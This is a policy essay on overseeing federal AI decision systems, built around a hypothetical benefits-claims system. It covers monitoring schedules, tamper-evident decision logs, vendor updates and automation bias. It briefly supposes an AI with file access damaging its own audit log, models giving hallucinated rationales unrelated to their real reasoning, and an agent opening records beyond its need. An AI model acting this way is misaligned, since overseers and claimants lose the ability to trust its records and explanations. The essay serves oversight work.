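If the benefits system wrongly denies someone's claim in week 12, the claimant may never learn that AI was involved. None of the seven minimum risk practices in OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires an agency to tell people that it used AI in a decision about them. Under the same memorandum, though, people in a pilot should, when possible, get enough notice to decide whether to take part. If the agency ran the benefits system as a pilot and then adopted it permanently, claimants could lose that notice just as the system began to affect far more of them.

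A claimant who finds the inventory can learn from it that the agency uses AI on claims like theirs, but not whether the system handled their own claim or whether a caseworker changed its recommendation.

Reasons for the decision are easier to get. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, requires an agency that denies a written application to give a brief statement of its grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory. A denial letter might cite missing proof of income. A claimant who sent that proof can say so and attach a copy, without knowing anything about the software. But the letter covers only that one denial, so the claimant would not learn from it that about 1,000 people a week were getting wrong answers. M-25-21 also does not require the agency to explain the AI's part in the decision.

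The claimant can then ask for the human review and appeal that M-25-21 requires "when appropriate". An agency may use an existing appeal process, and it should avoid burdening the person unnecessarily. A benefits program would normally have such a process, so the claimant's chances depend mainly on how well the program runs it. A reviewer may catch the AI's mistake by reading the original documents, but will probably repeat it if they read only the AI's summary of the file. A claimant who loses the appeal may be able to sue.

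An agency can also learn from appeals that something has changed. If one wrongly denied claimant in ten appeals, the agency would receive 40 such appeals a week before the update and 100 a week after it. Officials who counted successful appeals by the date of the original denial would eventually notice the jump. But appeals take time to decide, and each week in the meantime another 900 people would accept a wrong decision. An agency that learned of the fault this way should reopen those claims, but M-25-21 does not explicitly require it to, and its requirement for "appropriate mitigations" leaves the choice to the agency.

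The memorandum requires agencies to accept public feedback. This could help a legal aid office that has seen 30 identical denials alert the agency to the pattern, but it would not reverse any of the denials.

### Asking for the records

FOIA lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, though complicated requests often take much longer. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must justify its refusal to a judge. This is an advantage over the inventory, where the agency decides what to withhold without needing anyone's approval.

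The claimant, or more likely a lawyer or reporter working on many such cases, could ask for the system's impact assessment, the independent reviewer's comments, the signed acceptance of risk, the vendor's notice of the update and any monitoring results since launch. M-25-21 requires the agency to create several of these documents, so a requester can ask for them by name. Requests would be easier if the agency kept a fuller file on each system. The claimant could also ask for their own case file, which might show what the system recommended.

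The agency could refuse parts of the request. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and a vendor might claim that its test results qualify. The exemption for internal discussions before a decision could cover the reviewer's comments. Other exemptions protect personal privacy and some law enforcement techniques. An agency can use the same exemptions to keep a system out of the public inventory, so FOIA requests are more useful for getting detail about a listed system than for discovering an unlisted one.

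FOIA also doesn't require an agency to create records. If nobody at the benefits agency calculated the error rate after week 10, a request for it would produce nothing. Requesters may also have to sort through a lot of general policy. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, posted records stamped with a FOIA request number in a file named "DOGE AI". Page 207 reproduces a passage from M-25-21 on the duties of a Chief AI Officer. Anyone can read that passage without a request, and it isn't evidence of how any officer carried out those duties.

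Agencies reasonably object to disclosing everything because people could use the details to cheat. Many of the IRS's compliance tools give a tax return a risk score, and an official then decides whether to open an audit. If the IRS published the formula and the score that usually leads to an audit, some taxpayers would adjust their returns to stay just below it. This is a good reason to keep thresholds and formulas secret in fraud detection and law enforcement, but a poor one for ordinary eligibility rules, because an applicant who learns the rule and meets it is eligible.

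The risk of cheating also does not justify withholding figures on how well a system works. The benefits agency could publish the number of denials each month, the share that staff found wrong when they rechecked a sample, and the date of every vendor update. This information would not help anyone make a false claim, but it would let a legal aid lawyer see that wrongful denials had more than doubled just after an update.

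## The file kept on each system and the log of what it did

The benefits agency could publish those figures only if its staff had kept the records behind them. They would need a file describing the system, updated whenever the system changes, and a log with an entry for every claim. An auditor could learn from the file that the vendor installed an update in week 10, but would need the log to find out why one person lost their benefits in week 12. M-25-21 already requires agencies to document part of what belongs in the file, mainly in the impact assessment, but it does not require them to log each decision.

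### What belongs in the file

Caputo calls the file a Model and System Dossier. An agency would compile one whenever it adopted an AI system it meant to rely on in writing rules or deciding cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people suing the agency could point to any gaps in the file. Caputo draws on OMB's guidance, the European Union's AI Act and "model cards", the short documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it performs.

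The file begins with whether the system advises or decides, which of its outputs a human reviews, and whether the reviewers ever disagree with it. A record of those disagreements would help settle arguments over whether the system should be labeled high-impact.

The entry on data describes the system's training data, the data it processes in use, and any known gaps, so that an overseer can judge whether the system learned from suitable examples. If caseworkers used to be too harsh on seasonal workers, a system trained on their decisions has probably learned to be too harsh as well.

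Performance results show how often the system is wrong and for whom, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. Stress tests show what happened when testers tried to make the system fail. If the agency could not fix a weakness, it would have to explain why it launched the system anyway.

In the monitoring plan, the agency commits to a method for detecting drift and a result that will trigger a review. Caputo's example of drift is a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may do badly on claims involving long COVID. An overseer with the plan can check whether the agency did what it promised. The change log lists every retraining, new data source and update, with the reason for each. An auditor can use it to match a decision to the tests that applied at the time. Most logged changes would not reopen the agency's review.

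The file also lists the explanations the system can produce for a single decision and their known weaknesses. It names the officials who own the system, authorize changes and review its performance, so that an overseer knows whom to call. The last entry records what the vendor's contract lets the agency inspect, what the vendor withholds as a trade secret, and why.

Caputo would scale all this to the stakes, so a system that sorts incoming mail would need very little. A short, hypothetical dossier for the benefits system might read as follows at the end of week 12.

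| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role in the decision | Recommends approval or denial of every claim. A caseworker confirms each denial. Caseworkers rejected 1% of recommended denials last month. |
| Data | The vendor trained it on 600,000 past claims, few of them from self-employed people. |
| Performance | Before launch it wrongly denied 2% of test claims, and 4% of those from self-employed people. |
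| Stress tests | It missed some documents that testers had scanned sideways. The program head accepted this risk. |
| Monitoring plan | Staff recheck 400 random claims a week. A review starts if they find wrong denials in more than 4%. |
| Explanations | It writes one reason for each denial. Nobody has tested whether the reasons are accurate. |
| Changes | Week 10: the vendor installed version 2.4 without a test by the agency. Staff found 20 wrong denials among that week's 400 rechecked claims, up from 8 the week before. |
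| Responsible officials | The head of the claims program owns the system and can suspend it. A named analyst runs the weekly recheck. |
| Vendor limits | The agency may test the system on its own claims but may not see the code. The vendor keeps old versions for 90 days. |

The entry on changes is the most useful here because it lists the update next to the jump in errors. A congressional staffer without technical training could ask why the system was still running two weeks after errors passed the agency's own limit.

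### What the log must hold

A claimant can't learn from the file on a system what happened to their own claim, so the agency also needs the system's software to log each decision as it is made. Each log entry should record the time, the exact version of the model and the instructions it was running under, the documents it received, what it recommended, and what the caseworker then did.

Suppose the letter to the claimant cites missing proof of income, although the claimant sent a pay stub. The log shows that version 2.4 handled the claim at 10:14 on a Tuesday and received three documents but not the pay stub. A caseworker opened the recommendation and accepted it 21 seconds later. The pay stub is in the case file, dated the previous week, so the fault lies in the step that passes documents to the model. An investigator runs the same claim through version 2.3, which finds the pay stub and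 recommends approval.

The agency now knows what the update broke. Staff can search the log for every denial by version 2.4 that cites missing proof of income, compare those denials with the case files, and reopen the wrongly denied cases without waiting for appeals.

This works only if the entry is complete. Without the version number, the investigator could not tie the error to the update. Without the list of documents, it would look as if the claimant had forgotten the pay stub. The caseworker's timing matters too, because Caputo suggests that auditors look for officials who approve recommendations too fast to be checking them. The agency also has to save the original output, since some models give different answers to the same input and a rerun may not reproduce it.

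Systems that search for information or work in several steps need a longer log entry. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy from, drafted a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The first draft would have required such systems to report a summary of their intermediate steps, which model handled the request and why, and the sources they retrieved, with links and excerpts.

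### What records law makes agencies keep

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to make and keep records that adequately document their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated August 21, 2026, explains how this requirement applies to AI. Whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, sharing it or building it into an agency system. Using an AI system does not by itself create a record.

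A prompt is likely to be a record if staff save it in an agency system and then circulate it or use it for official purposes. For instance, an agency may require staff who answer information requests to keep the prompts they used to search for documents, in case it has to describe the search in court. An output is likely to be a record if staff save it and use it for official business. Rough research that an employee keeps for personal convenience and never uses is probably not a record.

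Logs, which the guidance calls audit trails, are harder to classify. Capturing a log for an investigation makes it a federal record, but keeping it inside the AI system does not. The benefits system's recommendation to deny a claim is very likely a record, because the agency relied on it. The rest of the entry, including the list of documents and the caseworker's 21 seconds, may not be one until somebody investigates. An agency does not need the National Archives' approval to delete material that is not a record. So by the time anyone suspected a problem with the update, the agency might have lawfully deleted the entries needed to check it.

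An agency can avoid this by treating the log as a record from the first day. It would have good grounds, because the guidance requires agencies' recordkeeping policies to allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected by government action. But each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record. The guidance also gives little direct help with claims systems, because the common uses it lists are office tasks: research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and editing.

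An agency can destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Two of the general schedules allow it to do so very soon. One covers "transitory" records, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial obligation to keep. It can destroy these as soon as it no longer needs them. The other covers "intermediary" records, which are used to produce a later record. The agency can destroy these as soon as the later record exists. Otherwise the period depends on the kind of document, so an agency must keep an email that AI drafted for as long as any other email.

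The intermediary category is a risk for claims, because an agency could argue that the AI's recommendation was only a step toward the denial letter and delete it once the letter went out.

The claimant would still have the letter, but the evidence of what went wrong would be gone. People can appeal a denial or sue over it, so the agency should keep the whole entry at least until both deadlines have passed.

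Congress could make an agency's AI funding conditional on keeping adequate records. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, suggests funding a future AI system that advises the president only if it creates and preserves adequate prompts, outputs and logs. The same condition would suit a system that decides claims.

### Keeping the log out of its operators' reach

The people with the easiest access to a log often have the most to lose from what it shows. For example, the head of the claims program signed the acceptance of risk, and the vendor wrote the faulty update. An AI system that can manage files could also damage its own log without trying to hide anything, such as when someone tells it to free up storage. According to the National Archives, some products let individual users switch off the audit trail.

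The account the system uses to write to the log should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them, and an office outside the program should control the storage. As a further safeguard, the software could compute a short code for each entry from its text and the code of the entry before. If someone later changes a word in entry 400, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Every night the agency would send the inspector general the latest code, a single line of text with no personal information in it. Nobody could then rewrite an earlier entry without creating a mismatch.

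The codes can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every claim. Auditors can test for missing entries by comparing the log with another record. If the agency mailed 20,000 decision letters in a week and the log has 19,400 entries, the auditors should ask why 600 letters have no entry.

### What the contract lets the agency see

Because contractors are involved in most deployed federal AI, an agency's access to these records usually depends on its contracts. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB memorandum M-25-22, sets out the rules for buying AI. The rules cover contracts put out for bids on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts renewed after that date. They do not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature.

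Under M-25-22, a contract must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system, for example every quarter. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use its own test data. The data should resemble real cases and be hidden from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the system to the test. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

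The benefits agency could use these audit rights to run version 2.4 on claims whose correct outcome it already knew, but the rights have limits. M-25-22 prohibits contract terms that stop officials from sharing the vendor's test results inside the agency, but it does not prohibit terms that bar publication. It only encourages agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before installing a new version. It also does not require contracts to provide for a log of individual decisions, so an agency that wants one has to ask for it.

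GSA's standard clause covers logs and data in more detail. After objections to the first draft, GSA published a narrower one in June 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a departure from its usual regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported an effective date of October 19 and some changes that industry groups had requested. The June terms therefore indicate what GSA wanted, but the wording in current contracts may differ.

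Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft covered only large language models that process government data. It would not have applied to the benefits system if that system were an older kind of model that scores claims. Where the draft did apply, the government would own all of the model's inputs and outputs, including logs, and could run its own automated tests without revealing them to the vendor.

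Some of the draft's privacy terms would have made it harder to reconstruct a decision. The draft required the vendor's audit logs to track processing without capturing any government data. For the denied claim, such a log might show that version 2.4 processed something at 10:14, but not which documents it read. The vendor would also have had to delete all government data, including backups, when the contract ended, unless the contracting officer directed otherwise in writing. These terms protect claimants' privacy, but they mean the agency must keep the full log itself and export anything it needs before changing vendors.

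Vendors object to parts of this on trade-secret grounds. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) argues that patents and copyright rarely protect a contractor's system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) or intermediate AI logs. That leaves trade secrecy as almost the only protection, and a company loses it if it cannot keep the material secret. The June draft partly accommodated these objections by letting vendors withhold source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and trade secrets.

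The concern is fair for a general method that a company sells to many customers. It is much weaker for the benefits system's instructions on when to deny a claim, since those are in effect the agency's rules. Confidential inspection would resolve most of the conflict, because an auditor can read a prompt without publishing it. Caputo would go further and bar any system too secret for outsiders to evaluate from making decisions that affect people's rights.

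Contractors also say they cannot hand over information they do not have. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) point out that most contractors build on another company's model. They cannot see inside that model or change the developer's standard terms, and they often learn of an update only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition represents companies that would bear the cost, but the difficulty is plausible. It asked GSA to excuse contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate, which would leave the agency without the information. Its better suggestion is that GSA negotiate terms with the large developers itself and give contractors a list of models to choose from.

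### Explanations written by AI

A language model's explanation of its recommendation may be the least reliable item in either record, although it is the easiest to read. The model can justify a denial with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result, or cite evidence that is not in the file. Caputo calls these hallucinated rationales. The model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation that produced the recommendation.

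Agencies can test an explanation against the system's behavior. Suppose the system recommends denying a claim and gives the applicant's high income as the reason. An analyst copies the claim, lowers the income to well below the limit and runs it again. If the system still recommends denial, something other than high income was enough to cause it. The analyst then changes the applicant's postal code, and the system recommends approval. The stated reason was at best incomplete, and the effect of the postal code is a serious problem for the agency. Caputo recommends tests like this, along with checks that all cited evidence exists.

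Human explanations have the same weakness. A caseworker can decide on instinct and write down a respectable reason afterwards, and Caputo thinks officials probably make more false statements than people expect. But an agency can run a thousand altered copies of a claim through a model, which it could never do with a caseworker.

The log should therefore separate what ordinary software recorded from what the model wrote about itself. If the software recorded that the model opened three documents, an investigator can generally rely on that. A summary of the model's reasoning, like the one in GSA's first draft, is another model output that someone has to check.

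### Privacy, storage and unread files

A complete log duplicates some of the most sensitive information the government holds. The benefits agency can reduce the risk by logging a reference to each document and a code that would reveal any change to it, while the document itself stays in the case file. That doesn't work for every system. An investigator could fully check a note from the VA's Ambient AI Scribe only against a recording of the appointment, which many patients would not want the VA to keep for years. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recordings long enough for patients and clinicians to correct the notes, and then keep only the draft and the clinician's edits.

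Storage is a smaller problem for claims. If each entry were five megabytes, the benefits system would produce 100 gigabytes a week, or about five terabytes a year, which a federal agency can easily afford. Keeping old versions of the model is harder. In the example, the vendor deletes them after 90 days, so an investigator looking at a denial from six months ago could read the log but not rerun the claim. Records law doesn't help, because the National Archives does not count unmodified commercial software as a federal record. M-25-22 does tell agencies to make sure the components needed to operate and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary, and the benefits agency could cite that when asking the vendor to keep old versions longer.

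Agencies are shorter on staff time than on storage. The coalition complained that GSA's draft would make every contractor employee who uses an AI tool log each use, which it considered unworkable. Logging each use would be excessive for someone tidying up an email. A claims system can write its own log, so the work is in reading it. After the IRS's AI governance team lost staff, a longer file on each system would not have helped it.

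Agencies might also fill their dossiers with defensive text in case someone sues, as they already do with the explanations they publish for new rules. A two-page limit on the main dossier, with test results attached separately, would discourage this. The software could fill in the weekly figures from the log and the staff's rechecks, and send them to a named official outside the claims program. In week 10, that official would have received a report of 20 wrong denials, up from 8.

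## Monitoring a system after launch and deciding when a change needs fresh review

If the benefits system's error rate were still 2%, a weekly sample of 400 claims would contain 20 or more wrong denials only about once in 4,700 weeks, so the official who received the week-10 report could be confident that something had changed. A count of 12 would have been much harder to interpret, because at the same error rate a sample would contain 12 or more about one week in nine. An agency therefore has to decide in advance what to count, how high a count should cause concern, and who must respond.

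M-25-21 requires monitoring but leaves these choices to each agency, and agencies have no settled practice to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, including staff from several federal agencies. Participants said they lacked baselines for normal performance and thresholds that would trigger a review. They also disagreed about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST recorded these opinions but did not test any monitoring method.

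### What to measure and who acts

A schedule for the hypothetical benefits system might look like this.

| Measure | How often | Result that triggers action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials in a random sample of 400 claims that staff decide again | Weekly | More than 16 | The program head restores the previous version or explains in writing why not |
| Wrong denials in a separate sample of 280 claims from self-employed people | Monthly | More than 6% | The analyst looks for the cause and reports to the civil rights office |
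| Recommended denials that caseworkers reject | Weekly | The rate stays flat while errors rise | Supervisors test the reviewers and cut their caseloads |
| Complaints and successful appeals, by date of denial | Weekly | Twice the usual number | The analyst rechecks an extra sample |
| Incidents, such as a whole office's claims being denied | As they happen | Any one | The program head suspends the system that day |

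The random sample matters most because it finds errors that nobody has complained about. The staff who recheck the claims should not see the AI's answer, or they may just agree with it. Complaints are easy to count but come from an unrepresentative group. One NIST workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A sudden doubling in complaints would still be a useful warning, even if the agency could learn little about the error rate from the total.

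The program head can keep the new version running after an alarm, but has to give a reason. An official outside the program should receive that reason too, because the program head is also responsible for the backlog.

Rechecking works for benefits because the case file usually shows whether a claim was valid. Other systems have no such record to check against. If a tool gives a tax return a low risk score and nobody audits the return, the agency never learns whether the score was right. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct answers for live systems are often late, expensive or unavailable. The tax agency could get some of these answers by auditing a few low-scoring returns chosen at random.

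### How many claims staff must recheck

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 2% one. It will sometimes mislead. In a false alarm, the system is working normally but the sample happens to contain many errors. The test's power is its chance of catching a real rise to 5% in a given week. Statisticians can estimate the sample size, n, from the normal curve:

n = [a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

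Here p₀ is the usual error rate, 0.02, and p₁ is the error rate the agency wants to catch, 0.05. The value of a is 1.645 if the agency will tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate and 3.090 if it will tolerate only 0.1%. For 90% power, b is 1.282. At the 5% false-alarm rate, the numerator is about 0.26 and the denominator is 0.0009, so staff need about 290 claims. At the 0.1% rate, they need about 560.

Those figures are slightly too low because the normal curve is only an approximation when errors are rare. The binomial formula gives the exact chance of each number of errors. By that formula, staff need 306 claims and an alarm at 11 or more wrong denials to keep false alarms to 5%. They need 651 claims and an alarm at 26 or more to keep false alarms to 0.1%.

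Because the agency runs the test every week, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year on average, with a 93% chance of at least one. Each would mean an investigation and perhaps a needless suspension, and staff who had dealt with several might ignore a real one. At the 0.1% rate, the chance of any false alarm in a year is only 5%, but the agency would have to recheck 651 claims a week instead of 306. If each claim takes half an hour, that would occupy about eight full-time employees instead of four.

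The agency's own rule, an alarm at more than 16 errors in 400, is a reasonable compromise. It produces a false alarm about once in 300 weeks. It has a 79% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 5% in the first week, and a 95% chance of catching it within two weeks. Each week the rise went undetected, another 600 people would be wrongly denied.

Small groups need their own samples. If self-employed people make 5% of claims, the weekly sample would include only about 20 of their claims. If the system wrongly denies 4% of their claims, then by the same formula staff would need a sample of about 280 to notice that this rate had doubled to 8%, which would take 14 weeks to collect. The schedule therefore includes a separate sample of their claims every month.

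### Drift

The update caused a sudden jump in errors, but drift often raises them slowly. A large employer might replace paper pay stubs with screenshots from a phone app, which the system reads badly. The rules for claims might change while the model keeps applying the old ones. People also adapt to the system, which Caputo points out can make it less accurate. For example, applicants might learn that a certain phrase gets claims approved.

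The weekly alarm is poor at catching a slow rise in errors. If the error rate rose slowly to 3%, the alarm would go off in only about one week in ten, while 200 extra people a week received wrong denials. Staff can catch such a rise by combining the weekly samples. Over eight weeks, they would expect 64 wrong denials among 3,200 claims at a 2% error rate and 96 at 3%, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

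Staff can also monitor the incoming claims. The software could count how many arrive with screenshots each day, without anyone having to judge whether the system handled them correctly. If the count rose, the analyst would know to recheck those claims, though the rise would not prove that errors had increased.

### Whether the human review is real

People often defer to a computer's recommendation even when their job is to check it, a habit known as automation bias. In the benefits example, a caseworker confirms every denial but may still miss the AI's mistakes for this reason. Caputo warns that if this happens across many cases, the human review that the law requires may hardly exist. Tracking the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, can help an agency find out whether reviewers are deferring to the AI.

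Suppose the system recommends 5,000 denials a week before the update. Caseworkers reject 1% of them, or 50, and rechecks show that about 400 wrong denials still get through. Even if every rejection was correct, the caseworkers caught only 50 of about 450 mistakes, or 11%. After the update, the system recommends 5,600 denials a week. Caseworkers still reject 1%, or 56, but 1,000 wrong denials now get through, so they catch at most about 5% of the mistakes. Reviewers who were reading the files would have rejected many more, because the number of wrong recommendations had more than doubled.

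An accurate system gives reviewers little to reject, so a low override rate does not by itself prove careless review. An agency also should not set a target for overrides, because caseworkers with a quota could reject claims at random. Workshop participants reminded NIST of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Caputo would treat it as evidence of failed oversight if an official's overrides looked random or if the official never overrode the system.

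A better test would add old claims that contain known mistakes to each caseworker's queue, without sending out any letters about them. Catching 18 of 20 planted errors would show that a caseworker is actually reviewing the claims. A caseworker who catches only three needs training, a smaller caseload or both. For the highest-stakes decisions, Caputo would also require officials to write their own reasons instead of clicking to accept the AI's.

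Recent evidence supports the concern, though it doesn't measure how often government reviewers catch errors. One clinical study cited by the VA's inspector general found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, meaning false content presented as fact, in AI-drafted notes. It classed 44% of those as major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information. Reviewers can easily stop looking for errors this rare, and omissions are especially hard to spot because reviewers have to remember what is missing.

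Time is another obstacle. In interviews for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), German officials said that staff already had heavy workloads and saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as one more burden. The case against relying on human review alone is strong, but an agency could get far better evidence by planting errors in its own caseworkers' queues.

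### What the VA's inspector general found

The VA, for example, had none of these measurements for its general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department had no way to measure how widely staff used them for clinical work. The best available clue was an internal discussion site about VA GPT, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Two employees had also built an app for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

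The VA applies the safeguards for high-impact AI to Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts notes, but staff were using the chat tools for much the same job without those safeguards. VA leaders had compared the tools to search engines, but the inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record.

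The VA could not trace the errors afterwards either. It had no label for AI-written notes, and its system for reporting patient safety problems had no category for AI. That system receives about 180,000 reports a year, but when the inspectors searched it, they found no mention of AI. The tools very likely contributed to at least one mistake or near miss. The patient safety center's AI lead explained that staff may file a report by what happened to the patient without recording that AI was involved.

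That center had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision, and it had met only once with the VA's digital health office about AI. Some of this was deliberate. VA leaders told the inspectors they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one cited guidance to minimize bureaucracy. M-25-21 does contain that guidance, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

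The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a warning memorandum published in January before the review was finished, led the VA to include patient safety staff in its AI governance and to plan an AI category for safety reports. In June the inspector general recommended that the VA define permitted clinical uses, consider the safeguards it applies to Ambient AI Scribe, and train staff to report AI errors. The department accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two outright. Its target date is April 2027, 18 months after the review began, and clinicians have had the tools throughout.

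The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. Colleagues had reviewed and evaluated their prompts, and the inspectors checked the output against the originals. The VA had given its clinicians tips and training but no centrally tested prompts.

One of the tools also changed around the time of the review. Neither could search the web during the inspection, so their knowledge was out of date. The VA later reported that Copilot Chat's web search was on. Web search could make some answers more current, but it could also bring unreliable pages into clinical work, and earlier tests would not have covered it.

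### When a change needs fresh review

If agencies had to restart the approval process for every small change, they would stop fixing their systems. Caputo proposes a test for a material model change, meaning an update that significantly alters outcomes, reasoning or who is affected. The test covers four kinds of effect, and the agency would decide in advance how large a shift in results counts as material.

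For the week-10 update, the test would begin with outcomes. The share of claims the system recommended denying rose from 25% to 28%. If the agency had set its limit at two percentage points, this three-point rise alone would make the update material.

The test for reasoning is whether different factors now drive the results. Version 2.4 recommended many more denials for missing proof of income, although the rules on income had not changed. Caputo suggests using technical tools to compare activity inside the old and new models on the same test cases. The benefits agency cannot see inside the vendor's model, but it can run identical claims through both versions and compare the reasons they give, though it should treat AI-written explanations with caution.

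Results for particular groups could move in the opposite direction from the overall figures. An update that mishandles pay stubs would hurt employees but might leave self-employed people, who seldom have them, no worse off. An agency that monitored only the group previously treated worst could miss the problem. The fourth factor is architecture, the basic structure of the system. Replacing one company's model with another's would count as a change in architecture. Version 2.4, a routine release of the same product, probably would not, but it was still plainly a material change.

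Caputo proposes that the agency then update the system dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects, with more process for larger changes. This process is lighter than the full public comment process for a new rule. But Caputo also argues that a model change that alters the standard being applied effectively amends the agency's rule, and should go through the existing legal process for amendments. The proposal does not clearly distinguish changes that need the amendment process from those that need only the lighter one.

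After the week-10 update, the agency needed to restore version 2.3 that day and reopen the wrongly denied claims. Public comment would have been the wrong response, because nobody at the agency wanted to deny people who had sent their pay stubs. The test would have helped most before installation, when staff could have run a few thousand old claims through version 2.4 and seen the extra denials without harming anyone.

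Updates that improve a system can be material too. If version 2.5 cut wrong denials from 2% to 1%, each week spent waiting for approval would leave 200 people wrongly denied. This is a strong argument for the lighter process, at least where tests show that no group does worse.

The agency should compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised denials by half a point would add up to five points without any of them crossing the two-point limit.

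Vought's memo M-25-21 defines a similar idea, a "significant modification", as a change that makes earlier tests, training or documents misleading. An agency's impact assessment must explain how the agency will reassess the system after such a change. The definition covers changes in the conditions or context of use as well as in the software, so it includes some cases of drift that Caputo's test could miss because that test starts from an update. However, M-25-21 sets no numerical limits for such changes and does not require the agency to notify the people affected.

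### Updates that nobody announced

An agency can't apply either test to an update it doesn't know about. Many commercial AI products run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can change them without the agency installing anything. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against policy before they went live.

A 2024 federal purchasing memorandum directed agencies to require that contractors give notice and get the agency's acceptance before adding new AI features or components, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*. Vought replaced it with M-25-22, which calls for purchased AI to "deliver consistent results" but only encourages performance checks before an update.

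GSA's first draft of its AI clause would have restored part of the duty. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reported that contractors would have had to give advance notice of certain changes to their AI systems. The government would also have been able to test systems continuously and suspend one if the contractor did not adequately address its concerns. An agency can ask for similar terms in its own contracts, whatever the standard clause contains. The most useful term would let the agency stay on a tested version for a fixed period, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

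Agencies can also detect silent updates themselves. Every night the benefits agency could send the system the same 1,000 old claims, whose correct outcomes it knows, and compare the answers with the previous night's. This would have detected version 2.4 within a day. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same claim, even a few different answers would suggest a change. Some models give different answers from one run to the next, so staff would first have to measure the usual variation. The agency should keep the test claims secret from the vendor and regularly replace some of them so that the set includes new kinds of documents.

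### AI agents

The benefits system only makes a recommendation, but an AI agent can carry out a series of steps, such as requesting a missing document, searching another department's database and drafting the letter. Its final answer can be right even if it opened records it had no reason to see, so rechecking outcomes alone is not enough.

Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from different agencies (three federal, two state and one city) about how their organizations supervise digital projects. The officials said project teams consult the data protection or security office when they start a project, use a new kind of data, move to a new stage or add a feature, but that supervision after approval generally isn't continuous. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI.

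Relations between project teams and these offices were often adversarial. The offices could veto projects, and approval could take several rounds of changes. Some officials described "self-censorship", in which teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to reviewers. Those who had brought reviewers into the project team from the start reported better results.

The researchers conclude that agents will make these problems worse. If the benefits agency used an agent that took 12 steps per claim, it would take 240,000 steps a week. If 1% of those were unusual enough to refer to another office, that office would receive 2,400 referrals a week. Schmitz and colleagues therefore propose giving more of the supervision to the staff whose work the agent does, with a central office keeping some control. Agents also work across departments, so each office may assume that another is responsible.

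The interviews covered existing digital projects, and the researchers inferred their conclusion about agents from them. All six officials had taken an AI course coordinated by the lead researcher, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Still, the inference is sensible, since an office that struggles to review a few projects a year cannot review thousands of actions a week.

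The researchers acknowledge that moving supervision to ordinary staff carries its own risk. Caseworkers would be supervising a system that also influences their decisions, and automation bias could affect both their supervision and their casework. They would need screens that describe the system's actions in the language of claims, such as "the agent asked this person twice for the same document". Software could block steps that are never allowed and record all others, while staff checked complete histories for a random sample of claims.

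### Reporting incidents

Monitoring helps other agencies only if they hear about the problems it finds. M-25-21 does not require agencies to report AI incidents to anyone. An agency whose system wrongly denied thousands of claims would have no duty under the memorandum to tell OMB or other users of the same product.

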